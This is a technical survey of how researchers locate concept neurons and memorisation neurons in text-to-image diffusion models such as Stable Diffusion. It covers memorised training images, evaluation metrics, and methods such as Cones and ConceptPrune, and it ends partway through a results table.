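# Concept neurons and memorisation neurons in text-to-image diffusion models

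## What are neurons and memorised images in a text-to-image model?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Researchers have studied the inner workings of Stable Diffusion far more often than those of any other such model. Robin Rombach and colleagues described it in 2022, and anyone can download it. It learned from LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web with about two billion English pairs. Most of the pictures it produces are new, but for a small number of captions it reproduces a training image almost exactly, from nearly any random starting point.

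Some researchers have found small groups of neurons that affect whether a subject or style appears in an image (concept neurons). Others have found small groups that the model needs in order to reproduce one particular training image from its caption (memorisation neurons). If a model can draw castles in general and also copies one photograph of a castle, does it use different neurons for each, or largely the same ones?

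### From noise to picture

Training starts from real images. The training program takes an image $x_0$, picks a timestep $t$ at random between 1 and $T$, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $t$ grows, so a small $t$ leaves the image almost intact and a large $t$ buries it. The denoiser, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy image, the timestep and an encoding $y$ of the caption, and has to predict the noise. Training lowers the squared error of that prediction:

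$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y)\rVert_2^2$$

Generation runs in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise $x_T$, which a random seed determines. The denoiser predicts the noise and the sampler removes a portion of it, repeating this typically for 50 steps. A different seed normally gives a different composition.

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image. An autoencoder network turns the image into a list of numbers, called the latent, and expands the final latent back into pixels. The prompt goes through a text encoder taken from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The encoder outputs one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and these vectors together form the text embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent has 16,384 numbers and the text embedding has 59,136 (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues,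 2026, *Finding Dori*). The encoder also adds a start marker before the prompt, and an end marker and padding after it. Because it processes tokens from left to right, the start marker carries no information about the prompt, and the end marker and padding summarise all of it (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*).

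A denoiser that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect. At each step the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt's embedding $e_p$ and once with the embedding of an empty string $e_\emptyset$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_p) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, e_\emptyset)\big)$$

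With $s = 0$ the prompt has no influence, and with $s = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for that prompt. A common setting is 7.5.

The term in brackets measures how strongly the text steers the image, and it is unusually large for memorised prompts. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used its size to separate 500 memorised prompts from 2,000 others. A single generation per prompt, stopped after its first step, gave an AUC of 0.960, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the text pulls the image towards the memorised image from the first step, whatever the starting noise, which makes the parts of the denoiser where text enters an obvious place to search first.

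### Cross-attention and feed-forward layers

The denoiser is a U-Net: a network that shrinks its input through a series of down blocks, passes it through a middle block, and enlarges it again through up blocks. Text enters through cross-attention, which Stable Diffusion's U-Net has in 16 layers. Let $z$ be the image representation inside the network, with one row per image position, and $y$ the text embedding, with one row per token. Three learned matrices produce queries from the image, and keys and values from the text:

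$$Q = zW_Q,\qquad K = yW_K,\qquad V = yW_V$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The layer compares each image position's query with every token's key ($d$ is the length of these vectors). The softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1 across the tokens, and the position receives the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. For a prompt about two dogs on grass, some positions give most of the weight to "dogs" and others to "grass". The queries and keys determine how much each token contributes to a position, while the value layer, the multiplication by $W_V$, determines what content the token contributes.

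Each layer computes attention several times in parallel. Each copy, called an attention head, has its own queries, keys and values, and an output matrix merges the results. A head is much larger than a neuron, and some researchers, including Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, treat heads as the right units to search.

Each transformer block contains attention layers and a feed-forward layer, which applies two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them to each image position separately. The feed-forward layer has no direct access to the prompt and receives information from the text only as part of the image representation. A unit that matters in a feed-forward layer may therefore play a different role from one that matters in a value layer, even if switching off either one stops the model from reproducing the same memorised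 image.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

Both kinds of layer multiply an input vector by a matrix. Output number $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

"Neuron" usually means one output, $h_i$. A weight is one entry of the matrix, $W_{ij}$, and connects a single input to a single output. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" in the usual sense. They search for memorisation neurons in the value layers and switch a neuron off by setting its output to zero. Other researchers have scored and removed single weights, in feed-forward layers for memorised images and in attention layers for particular subjects. The word "neuron" is also used for these weights in this literature.

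In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each token's vector has 768 entries, so one value-layer neuron has 768 incoming weights, and switching off four neurons disables 3,072 weights. "A few neurons" in one paper and a small percentage of weights in another may therefore be changes of similar or very different size. From here on, "neuron" means one output of a layer and "weight" means one matrix entry, whichever word the original paper used.

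### Whole copies and partial copies

A memorised prompt is a training caption that makes the model reproduce all or part of a training image regardless of the seed. In the extreme case, called verbatim memorisation, the output matches the training image almost pixel for pixel. For example, Stable Diffusion reproduces several podcast covers from its training data this closely when given their captions.

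In template memorisation, a looser form, part of the image recurs exactly while other details vary. Webster (2023) first described it in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, using the example of a shop's photograph of a furnished room. The room stays the same from one generation to the next, but the carpet changes colour. The retailer had published the same photograph many times with different carpets and similar captions, so the training data contained many copies of the room but few of each carpet.

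Most verbatim copies also result from repetition in the training data. Webster reports that nearly a third of LAION's two billion images are near duplicates of others. Duplication alone isn't enough, since many heavily duplicated images are never copied. Copied images more often had the same caption on every duplicate.

### The 500 prompts

Most of the studies share one dataset of 500 memorised LAION captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Wen and colleagues assembled with a tool built by Webster. Webster noticed that a memorised caption yields a recognisable copy after a single denoising step, whereas an ordinary caption yields a blur. He therefore ran the denoiser only once on each caption, where an earlier method had needed 500 full generations. He started with the captions of the two million most duplicated images, kept the captions for which the denoiser changed the starting noise most,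 and checked the top candidates against the training images.

There are fewer distinct memorised images than the 500 prompts suggest. *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) examined Webster's own list for the same model and counted 325 prompts but only 111 distinct images, treating pictures with a shared layout as one. Kowalczuk and colleagues work with only 112 verbatim images from the 500 prompts.

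The original images are slowly disappearing as well. Hintersdorf and colleagues could not obtain 16 of the 500 training images in 2024. Later that year, *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes* (2024) kept the 454 prompts whose images were still accessible, and *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) used 430. Some of the decline may be due to differences in how each group searched. Researchers, including Lian and colleagues, were still using the list in late 2026.

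Comparable lists for newer models are scarce, partly because those models have fewer memorised images. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed duplicates from the training data, and whole-image copies nearly disappeared, though partial ones remained. Hintersdorf and colleagues ran Webster's tools on Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF, another deduplicated model, and reported no properly memorised prompts, although Webster had found a few exact copies in each.

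The search also depends on having the training captions, and by 2024 LAION was no longer accessible. Hong and colleagues instead searched for prompts directly. Their program swaps words in a sentence, one at a time, and favours swaps that enlarge the bracketed term in the guidance formula. A reverse image search then checks the web for the resulting picture, and a person confirms the match. Finding each memorised image took about two hours of computing on one high-end processor.

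| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact copies (Webster) | Template copies (Webster) | Prompts (Hong and colleagues) | Distinct images (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 | 3,000 | 151 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 | 1,500 | 55 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 | 309 | 51 |
| Realistic Vision (a retrained Stable Diffusion 1) | No | 90 | 32 | 1,352 | 148 |

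Given these lists, Kowalczuk and colleagues slightly overstate things when they call Stable Diffusion 1.4 the only model with a comprehensive public set. But the alternatives contain few distinct images, and source images also become unavailable over time. When Majhi and Bagchi (2026) audited the Stable Diffusion 1.4 part of MemBench for *The Null Is the Hard Part*, they could retrieve only 61 source images. *Steering Away from Memorization* found so few verified prompts for the larger SDXL that it created its own, by training the model further on 51 of Webster's image-caption pairs until the model copied them. Nearly everything known about memorisation neurons therefore concerns one model from 2022 and perhaps a hundred or so pictures.

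### Measuring copying, relevance and quality

The SSCD score measures copying. SSCD is a network trained to recognise copies of an image even after small edits. It converts each image into a vector, and the score for two images is the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for identical images. Most of the studies count a score above 0.7 as a copy, though some use 0.5.

The score works well for verbatim copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and compared them with the caption's original training image. They labelled a prompt verbatim if the best score passed 0.7 and template otherwise. The typical score was 0.83 for the verbatim group and 0.04 for the template group, no higher than for unrelated pictures. Wen and colleagues had said that the score exceeds 0.7 across the whole dataset. Most likely, they compared each generation with whichever training image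 it resembled, rather than with the one its caption belonged to. If so, the template group may also include some exact copies of training images that belong to other captions.

Partial copies make the SSCD score unreliable in a second way. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows generated images that copy the same region of a training image but score on opposite sides of 0.5 because the rest of the picture differs. The choice of reference image can matter even more. Majhi and Bagchi generated 1,576 images from memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 2. Only 40 scored above 0.5 against the image matched to their caption, but 1,184 did against some image in the same collection, mostly photographs of floors. A low SSCD score after switching off neurons is therefore good evidence against a verbatim copy but weak evidence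 against a template copy.

An intervention could stop copying by making the model output only noise, so it also has to be judged on whether the images still fit their prompts. The CLIP score measures this fit as the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text. Scores fall in a narrow range, so a drop of a few hundredths is serious. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) takes 0.299 as normal for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and treats anything below 0.254 as unacceptable for verbatim prompts. However, Hong and colleagues found distorted images that still had a high CLIP score.

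FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures general image quality. It passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through an image-recognition network, then compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the resulting features:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better, and Kowalczuk and colleagues report 14.44 for the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers usually compute the score using captions from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Because it summarises thousands of pictures in one number, it can miss narrow damage. A model that had lost only the ability to draw castles would probably score about the same as before.

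## How were neurons for one particular subject first found?

Liu, Feng and colleagues (*Cones*, 2023) took the term "concept neuron" from brain research, where it refers to cells in the human temporal lobe that respond to a particular concept. They wanted to know whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 also stores different subjects in different components. Their "neurons" are single weights. To find them, they took three to five photographs of a new subject, such as a particular cat, and looked for weights that, if removed, would make the model draw that subject.

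People want pictures of their own dog or sofa, and no prompt describes either well enough. DreamBooth (2022) solves this by retraining all of the model's weights on a few photographs of the subject. The training captions contain an invented identifier, usually written V*. After training on photographs of a particular cat, the prompt "a V* cat on a beach" produces that cat on a beach. Cones has the same goal but only sets weights to zero.

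### Where the search takes place

Liu and colleagues searched only the key and value matrices of the attention layers. They based this choice on Custom Diffusion, a lighter alternative to DreamBooth that Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, had introduced a few months earlier. Kumari and colleagues first retrained the whole model on pictures of a new subject and measured how far each layer moved, relative to its original size:

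$$\Delta_l = \frac{\lVert \theta'_l - \theta_l \rVert}{\lVert \theta_l \rVert}$$

The weights of the cross-attention layers changed much more than those of the self-attention layers (where image positions exchange information) or the rest of the network, although cross-attention holds only 5% of the parameters. Custom Diffusion therefore retrains only the key and value matrices of cross-attention, which receive the text, and the embedding of V*.

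Cones measures success with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sub}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pr}}$$

The first part is the model's error when it reconstructs the subject's photographs from noisy versions, given the prompt "a V* cat". The second is the same error for pictures of other cats with their own prompts, weighted by $\lambda$. Without the second part, the model might draw every cat as the one in the photographs. A low total means the model draws this cat when the prompt contains V* and can still draw other cats.

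### The criterion

Take a single weight $\theta$ and multiply it by a number $\alpha$ slightly below 1. To a first approximation, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(\alpha\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}}{\partial \theta}$$

Since $1-\alpha$ is positive, the loss falls exactly when the weight times its gradient is positive:

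$$\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}}{\partial \theta} > 0$$

This is the criterion for a concept neuron in Cones. Liu and colleagues let the amount of shrinkage depend on the same product, with a small step size $\rho$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \rho\,\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}}{\partial \theta}$$

The loss then falls by about $\rho$ times the square of the product.

Suppose a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. The product of weight and gradient is 0.1, so $\alpha$ is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.99$ and the weight becomes 0.495. This change of −0.005 lowers the loss by about 0.001. A weight of −0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 gives the same product and also moves towards zero, to −0.495. If the weight is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the product is negative, and the weight doesn't qualify because shrinking it would raise the loss.

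Liu and colleagues consider only shrinking because it has a natural end point at zero, whereas a weight could grow without limit.

The criterion alone would select far too many weights. If the signs of weights and their gradients were unrelated, about half of all weights would qualify by coincidence, so the selection has to depend mostly on a threshold. The approximation is also reliable only for small changes. In the example, extending the straight line until the weight reaches zero predicts a fall of 0.1, a hundred times the fall from the first step. That prediction holds only if the gradient stays at 0.2 throughout, and the gradient could instead change sign when the weight reaches 0.3.

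### The algorithm

To deal with this, Liu and colleagues check the product at several values of each weight and add up the results. Algorithm 1 in their paper works as follows:

1. Start from the model's original weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for all key and value weights at once.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient and add the product to that weight's running total.
4. Multiply each weight by 1 minus $\rho$ times its product, then return to step 2, until there are $K$ samples.
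5. Go back to the original weights and set to zero every weight whose total exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

The example weight contributes 0.1 in the first round and, if its gradient stays the same, 0.099 in the second. A weight with a small product changes slowly and contributes little each round, so weights with an unclear effect tend to stay below the threshold. But the samples may not get close to zero. With a constant gradient, the example weight would still be about 0.46 at its tenth sample. The derivation also covers only one weight at a time, whereas in practice all the weights change together, so each gradient depends on how the others have changed.

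In practice, Liu and colleagues use a faster version. They attach a multiplier $\xi$ to every weight, start all the multipliers at 1, and train the multipliers by ordinary gradient descent while the weights themselves stay fixed. The derivative of the loss with respect to a multiplier is the familiar product:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(\xi\theta)}{\partial \xi} = \theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}}{\partial (\xi\theta)}$$

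After $K$ steps, a multiplier's distance from 1, divided by the step size, roughly equals the running total from Algorithm 1. Multipliers that have fallen far enough become 0, and the rest return to 1. The shortcut assumes that the weights stay close to their original values during the search, even though the selected weights become zero afterwards.

Cones says that a few gradient computations are enough to find the weights, and that switching them off needs no further training. However, the search is itself a form of training that produces a list of weights to delete. It takes 1,000 training steps for a single subject, compared with 800 for DreamBooth and 600 for Custom Diffusion in the same experiments.

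The derivative was already used in pruning, the removal of unneeded weights to make a network smaller. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) used it to decide which connections to keep before training. It ignored the derivative's sign, because a large value, whether positive or negative, means that the connection affects the loss. The sign is essential in Cones, because a large negative product would mark a weight that the model needs to draw the subject, and Cones leaves all such weights in place.

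### How well it works

For one subject, Cones sets an average of 1.32% of the attention weights to zero. Storing their positions takes 1.43 MB, compared with 72 MB for Custom Diffusion and 3.3 GB for DreamBooth. At four bytes per position, 1.43 MB corresponds to about 360,000 weights, which is a small share of the layers' weights but more than a hundred times the number of weights feeding into four value-layer neurons.

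To evaluate the pictures, Liu and colleagues generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts. Text alignment is the CLIP score between an image and its prompt with the identifier removed. Image alignment is the CLIP similarity between the image and the subject's photographs, averaged over subjects if there are several.

| Subjects | Weights zeroed by Cones | Cones (text / image) | Custom Diffusion (text / image) | DreamBooth (text / image) |
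|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32% | 0.361 / 0.725 | 0.352 / 0.722 | 0.344 / 0.731 |
| 2 | 2.43% | 0.337 / 0.698 | 0.314 / 0.685 | 0.283 / 0.673 |
| 3 | 4.54% | 0.301 / 0.685 | 0.289 / 0.669 | 0.263 / 0.631 |
| 4 | 7.01% | 0.285 / 0.653 | 0.269 / 0.632 | 0.238 / 0.597 |

The three methods perform similarly with one subject, but Cones leads on both measures when there are more, by modest margins over Custom Diffusion. Some of the fall in image alignment is unavoidable, because a picture of four things resembles each of them less than a picture of that thing alone would.

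To find the weights for several subjects, Liu and colleagues started with the sets for single subjects. They found the weights for a cat and for a wooden pot separately, zeroed both sets together, and got pictures containing both, which they call additivity. For better quality, they then ran the search again with the sum of the subjects' losses, restricted to weights already in the combined set. The sizes in the table don't quite fit this account. Four sets of 1.32% can cover at most 5.28% of the weights, so a search restricted to them can't return 7.01%. The single-subject sets must have been larger in those runs, possibly because the learning rate was higher when there were several subjects.

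The paper presents Cones as the first method to put four chosen subjects into one image, but in a later test it often failed to do so. In *Cones 2*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the original method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and asked 25 people whether each image contained the particular subjects it was supposed to. The share of yes answers was 69.60% for one subject, 57.50% for two, 37.94% for three and 28.75% for four. DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion did slightly worse with four, at about 25%. The first paper's user study hid this kind of failure because the researchers showed people only the best two of 50 images for each prompt. *Cones 2* also found that the original method mixes up similar subjects, so two particular dogs in one picture tend to take on each other's features.

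### Why does deleting weights make a subject appear?

In Cones, zeroing the selected weights makes the cat appear, because those weights had been making the output for "a V* cat" less like the photographs. If they stored the cat, zeroing them should make it disappear. They can't be where the model stored a connection between V* and this cat, because nobody had taught it one.

Liu and colleagues say they aim to learn how the model "memorizes subjects in its parameter space". As evidence of a special link between the weights and the subject, they report that the attention map for V*, which shows how strongly each image position attends to that token, has no clear shape before the deletion but shows the subject's outline afterwards. This change confirms that the deletion works, but it would also appear if the search had created the link rather than found it.

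They also found that precision hardly matters. Retraining the selected weights with 32-bit numbers, 16-bit numbers or only four possible values worked about as well as setting them to zero. They take this as a sign that the weights control the subject robustly. It also suggests that most of the information about the subject is in which weights are selected, since their final values make so little difference.

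Research on other networks shows how much can be achieved by choosing which weights to set to zero. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) froze the weights of a network trained to recognise everyday objects. For each new task, they learned only which weights to set to zero, plus a new final layer. For example, deleting the first and last of the weights 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1 leaves a filter with the weights 0.9 and −0.5, and deleting others gives a different filter. This method adapted the network to distinguish 196 models of car, even though the deleted weights did not store knowledge about cars. Its error rate was 11.87%, compared with 12.49% for a network with fully retrained weights and 54.66% for one with only a new final layer.

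In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues gave a large image-recognition network random weights and, without ever changing them, searched for the best subset to keep. The subset they found was as accurate as a smaller network trained in the usual way. Random weights contain no knowledge of images, so the network's ability came entirely from the choice of which weights to keep.

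Describing a subject also takes much less data than the Cones list contains. Instead of deleting weights, *Cones 2* describes each subject with a single vector, which it adds to the text embedding of a word such as "cat". The vector takes up 4.8 KB, about a three-hundredth of the 1.43 MB list, and on one subject it scores almost the same as the original method (0.725 against 0.722 for image alignment, 0.330 against 0.331 for text alignment). If 4.8 KB can describe a subject that well, then a choice of which weights to delete, out of millions, can too.

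Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Parameters Matter*, trained a small network to decide which weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to set to zero, with a different choice for each image and each denoising step. This improved ordinary pictures, lowering FID on one COCO test from 23.39 to 21.88, and it also worked for personalisation. Yet they conclude that deletion "does not enable learning of new knowledge". That is compatible with Cones if the model can already draw cats with every sort of coat and face, and the deletion only ties one combination to V*. On that view, the remaining weights contain most of what the model needs to draw the cat.

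The improvement in images after deletion also shows that zeroing weights can lower a loss for reasons unrelated to any subject. Some of the weights that Cones selects may be harmful in general, and the second part of its loss, which rewards good pictures of other cats, would also favour selecting these weights.

### Do different subjects use different weights?

Liu and colleagues call their concept neurons "well disentangled", meaning that different subjects have largely separate sets. Their evidence comes from one layer, where the cat and the wooden pot share 2.42% of their concept neurons. An overlap this low could also occur by chance, because two small random sets rarely share many neurons.

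Suppose each set contains a fraction $p$ of the layer's weights, chosen at random. A weight belongs to both with probability $p^2$ and to at least one with probability $2p - p^2$, so the expected share of common weights is

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

At the average density for one subject, $p = 0.0132$, the overlap expected by chance is 0.66%. In a layer of 100,000 weights, each set would have 1,320 members, and two random sets would share about 17. An overlap of 2.42% would be about 62 weights, so at average density the cat and the pot share between three and four times as many weights as two random sets would. If the 2.42% is a percentage of one subject's set instead of both sets together, the chance figure is 1.32% and the observed overlap is still nearly twice as high.

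The comparison depends on the density of this layer, which may differ from the average. If each set covered about 4.7% of the layer, chance alone would produce the 2.42% overlap. Only at a higher density would the two subjects share fewer weights than random sets, as expected if they were really separate. At lower densities, they share somewhat more weights than random sets would, and the overlap is small mostly because the method selects few weights.

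Some excess over chance would be unsurprising, because the criterion multiplies by the weight and so favours large weights whatever the subject. It also favours weights that harm images in general.

The layer is also an odd choice for this comparison because it appears to be a self-attention layer, where the keys and values come from the image representation instead of the text embedding. Its full name ends in "attn1.to_v", where "to_v" is the value matrix. Each transformer block in Stable Diffusion's code has two attention layers, and a comment in a copy on Hugging Face labels attn1 as self-attention and attn2 as cross-attention. *Transformer for Stable Diffusion U-Net*, an annotated version of the code, labels them the same way.

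So unless the layer was misnamed, the only published overlap figure is for a self-attention layer, which never receives the prompt directly. Custom Diffusion's reasons for choosing key and value matrices don't apply to that layer either, since Kumari and colleagues had found that self-attention layers changed less than cross-attention layers. The overlap might be higher or lower in the cross-attention layers, which receive the words "cat" and "pot".

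A subject may not have one definite set. In the same layer, Liu and colleagues also searched for the cat and the pot together from scratch. The resulting set shared 53.27% of its weights with the two separate sets combined. That is far more than chance would give for sets this sparse, but nearly half the weights differed even though the subjects, photographs and model were the same. Apparently, several different deletions can produce the same cat and pot.

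Later personalisation methods still selected a small set of neurons for each subject but no longer relied on deleting them. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, credit Cones as the first method to select neurons in text-to-image models, and they retrain the weights they select. *SCNS* (2026) also retrains selected weights, using only 0.41% of the model's parameters per subject.

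Liao and colleagues also had to deal with weights that matter for all images. They score each cross-attention weight by its absolute size times the size of its input from the text embedding, and keep the highest. When they compared the selections for a growing number of unrelated prompts, about 53% of the selected weights were the same every time. They concluded that these weights serve image generation in general, and removed from each subject's set every weight also selected for 20 varied prompts. Their score is cruder than the one in Cones because it ignores whether the subject appears, so the 53% can't be compared with the 2.42%. But a set of weights found from one subject's prompts alone can be mostly weights that the model uses for any picture.

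## How are neurons for a general style or object found?

The cat in Cones was new to Stable Diffusion, so the researchers could only look for weights whose removal made it appear. The model can already draw churches, parachutes and Van Gogh-style paintings, so researchers can look for the parts it uses to draw each one, switch them off, and check whether the concept disappears from new images while other subjects still appear.

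Researchers usually rank neurons first, often by correlation. For example, a neuron may be more active when the prompt mentions Van Gogh, but that alone doesn't show that it contributes to the style. Switching neurons off and generating the image again tests for a causal effect, but only for the whole group switched off together.

### Tracing whole layers

The earliest searches covered layers, not neurons. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a technique from research on language models. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", they ran Stable Diffusion in three ways:

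1. In the clean run, the model generated the image normally.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", and the style disappeared.
3. In the restored run, they repeated the corrupted run but copied one layer's output from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the restored image matched the original prompt again, as measured by the CLIP score, that layer's output was enough to bring the style back. Basu and colleagues tested 70 layers of the U-Net in this way. Many different layers could restore a concept, and which ones did depended on the kind of concept. The U-Net's first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. Cross-attention layers mostly had little effect. In the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject's name could restore a concept.

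Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied the method to other models. They found no such single layer in the text encoders of SDXL and DeepFloyd IF, and no layer with a strong effect in DeepFloyd's U-Net. They proposed a different test, LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the concept ("a house in the style of a painting") and gives the other layers the original prompt. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt in two of the 16 cross-attention layers was enough to remove a style, and a different pair controlled objects. Five people judged 132 pairs of images from several models and confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of cases.

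The two results on cross-attention are compatible because the tests measure different things. Causal tracing tests whether one layer is enough to bring a concept back when every other layer works from a corrupted prompt, while LocoGen tests whether the concept survives when a few layers lose the information. A layer that can't bring the concept back on its own can still be necessary.

Basu and colleagues also made an early search for style neurons in the 2024 paper. They recorded the outputs of the key and value matrices in the layers that LocoGen had identified, for prompts with and without an artist's style. They then ranked the neurons by z-score, which measures how far a neuron's average output differs between the two groups of prompts relative to its normal variation. This ranking is correlational. They next switched off the 30, 50 or 100 highest-ranked neurons out of 1,280, and the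 style faded more as the number increased. Image quality also fell, which they attribute to neurons that also carry information about other things.

### ConceptPrune's selection rule

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, searched the feed-forward layers and selected single weights. Their starting point was Wanda, a method for making language models smaller by deleting unimportant weights. A weight $W_{ij}$ contributes $W_{ij}x_j$ to output $i$ of its layer. The Wanda score estimates the typical size of this contribution:

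$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert x_j\rVert_2$$

The norm $\lVert x_j\rVert_2$ combines the values of input $j$ over all prompts and image positions. Wanda normally deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row of the matrix, but Chavhan and colleagues instead delete some of the highest-scoring ones.

They compute the score twice, once for target prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and once for a contrast set of reference prompts such as "a cat", starting from the same noise. At a given denoising step, they select a weight in the second matrix of a feed-forward layer if it meets two conditions:

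- Its score for the target prompts is in the top $k$% of its row.
- Its score for the target prompts is higher than its score for the reference prompts.

For example, a weight of 0.2 might have an input whose norm is 5 for the target prompts and 3 for the reference prompts. Its scores are then $0.2 \times 5 = 1.0$ and $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$. It meets the second condition because 1.0 is greater than 0.6, and the method selects it if 1.0 is also among the top $k$% of scores in its row.

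The same weight appears on both sides of the second comparison, so its size cancels out and the result depends only on the norms (5 against 3). All the weights that receive this input therefore pass or fail the second condition together. In effect, the second condition selects neurons in the middle of the feed-forward layer, and the first determines which of their outgoing connections to delete.

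ConceptPrune also requires no minimum difference, so an input with a norm of 3.01 for the target prompts and 3.00 for the reference prompts passes. If the two sets of prompts differed only by random variation, about half the inputs would still pass. ConceptPrune would then return a list of weights even for a meaningless concept, and most of them would be important for images in general, because the first condition favours large contributions. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that a weight is related to Van Gogh.

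The selection can differ from one denoising step to the next, so Chavhan and colleagues take the union over the early steps. If $M_t$ is the list of weights selected at step $t$, they delete every weight in

$$M = M_T \cup M_{T-1} \cup \dots \cup M_{T-\hat t}$$

They used $k = 2$ and $\hat t = 10$, out of 50 denoising steps, for styles and objects, and $k = 1$ and $\hat t = 9$ for nudity. They found that the early steps were enough to remove a concept, probably because the model determines styles and objects before it adds fine detail. The deletion is permanent, so it applies at every step.

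Chavhan and colleagues report that the selected weights make up less than 3% of the matrices they searched and about 0.12% of the whole model. In a U-Net with some 860 million weights, that is about a million, nearly three times as many as Cones deletes for one subject. The total may be higher, since they define the 3% using the list for a single step, before taking the union across steps.

### What happens when the weights are deleted

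For styles, Chavhan and colleagues tested five painters with 50 prompts each, made from painting titles and the artist's name. They measured the CLIP similarity between each image and its prompt, multiplied by 100, and the share of images that matched their prompt less well than the original model's image did. For unrelated images, they used 30,000 COCO captions. The other methods in the table retrain the model or rewrite its cross-attention weights.

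| Method | Similarity to style prompts (lower is better) | Images less similar than before | COCO FID (lower is better) | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42.1 | – | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| ConceptPrune | 26.9 | 94.0% | 16.9 | 29.9 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 28.4 | 82.4% | 20.9 | 29.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 32.4 | 65.2% | 17.5 | 31.3 |
| UCE | 32.8 | 44.0% | 15.7 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 34.1 | 49.2% | 15.9 | 30.7 |

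ConceptPrune removes styles most strongly, but it also makes ordinary images somewhat worse. A model that could no longer draw the subject of the painting would also score well on both style measures, so they alone can't show that the deletion removed only the style.

As a control, Chavhan and colleagues also deleted weights that met the first condition, being in the top $k$% for the target prompts, but scored higher for the reference prompts. This removed the object and left the Van Gogh style, the opposite of the main result. It is the best evidence in the paper that the contrast with the reference prompts matters, although they show it only through example pictures.

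The same procedure can contrast two concepts with each other. With prompts about men as the target and prompts about women as the reference, or the reverse, deleting the neurons it found changed the apparent gender of people in 35 professions about 87% of the time. Some of the failures were images that no longer contained a person.

To test the method on objects, the researchers erased ten classes one at a time, generated 500 images per class, and labelled them with a standard image classifier. The classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8% of images on average and the other objects in 80.4%. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), whose own method, CAD, also deletes weights, repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got noticeably worse results for ConceptPrune.

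| Method | Erased class, Chavhan and colleagues | Other classes, Chavhan and colleagues | Erased class, Nguyen and colleagues | Other classes, Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | – | 78.2% | 78.2% |
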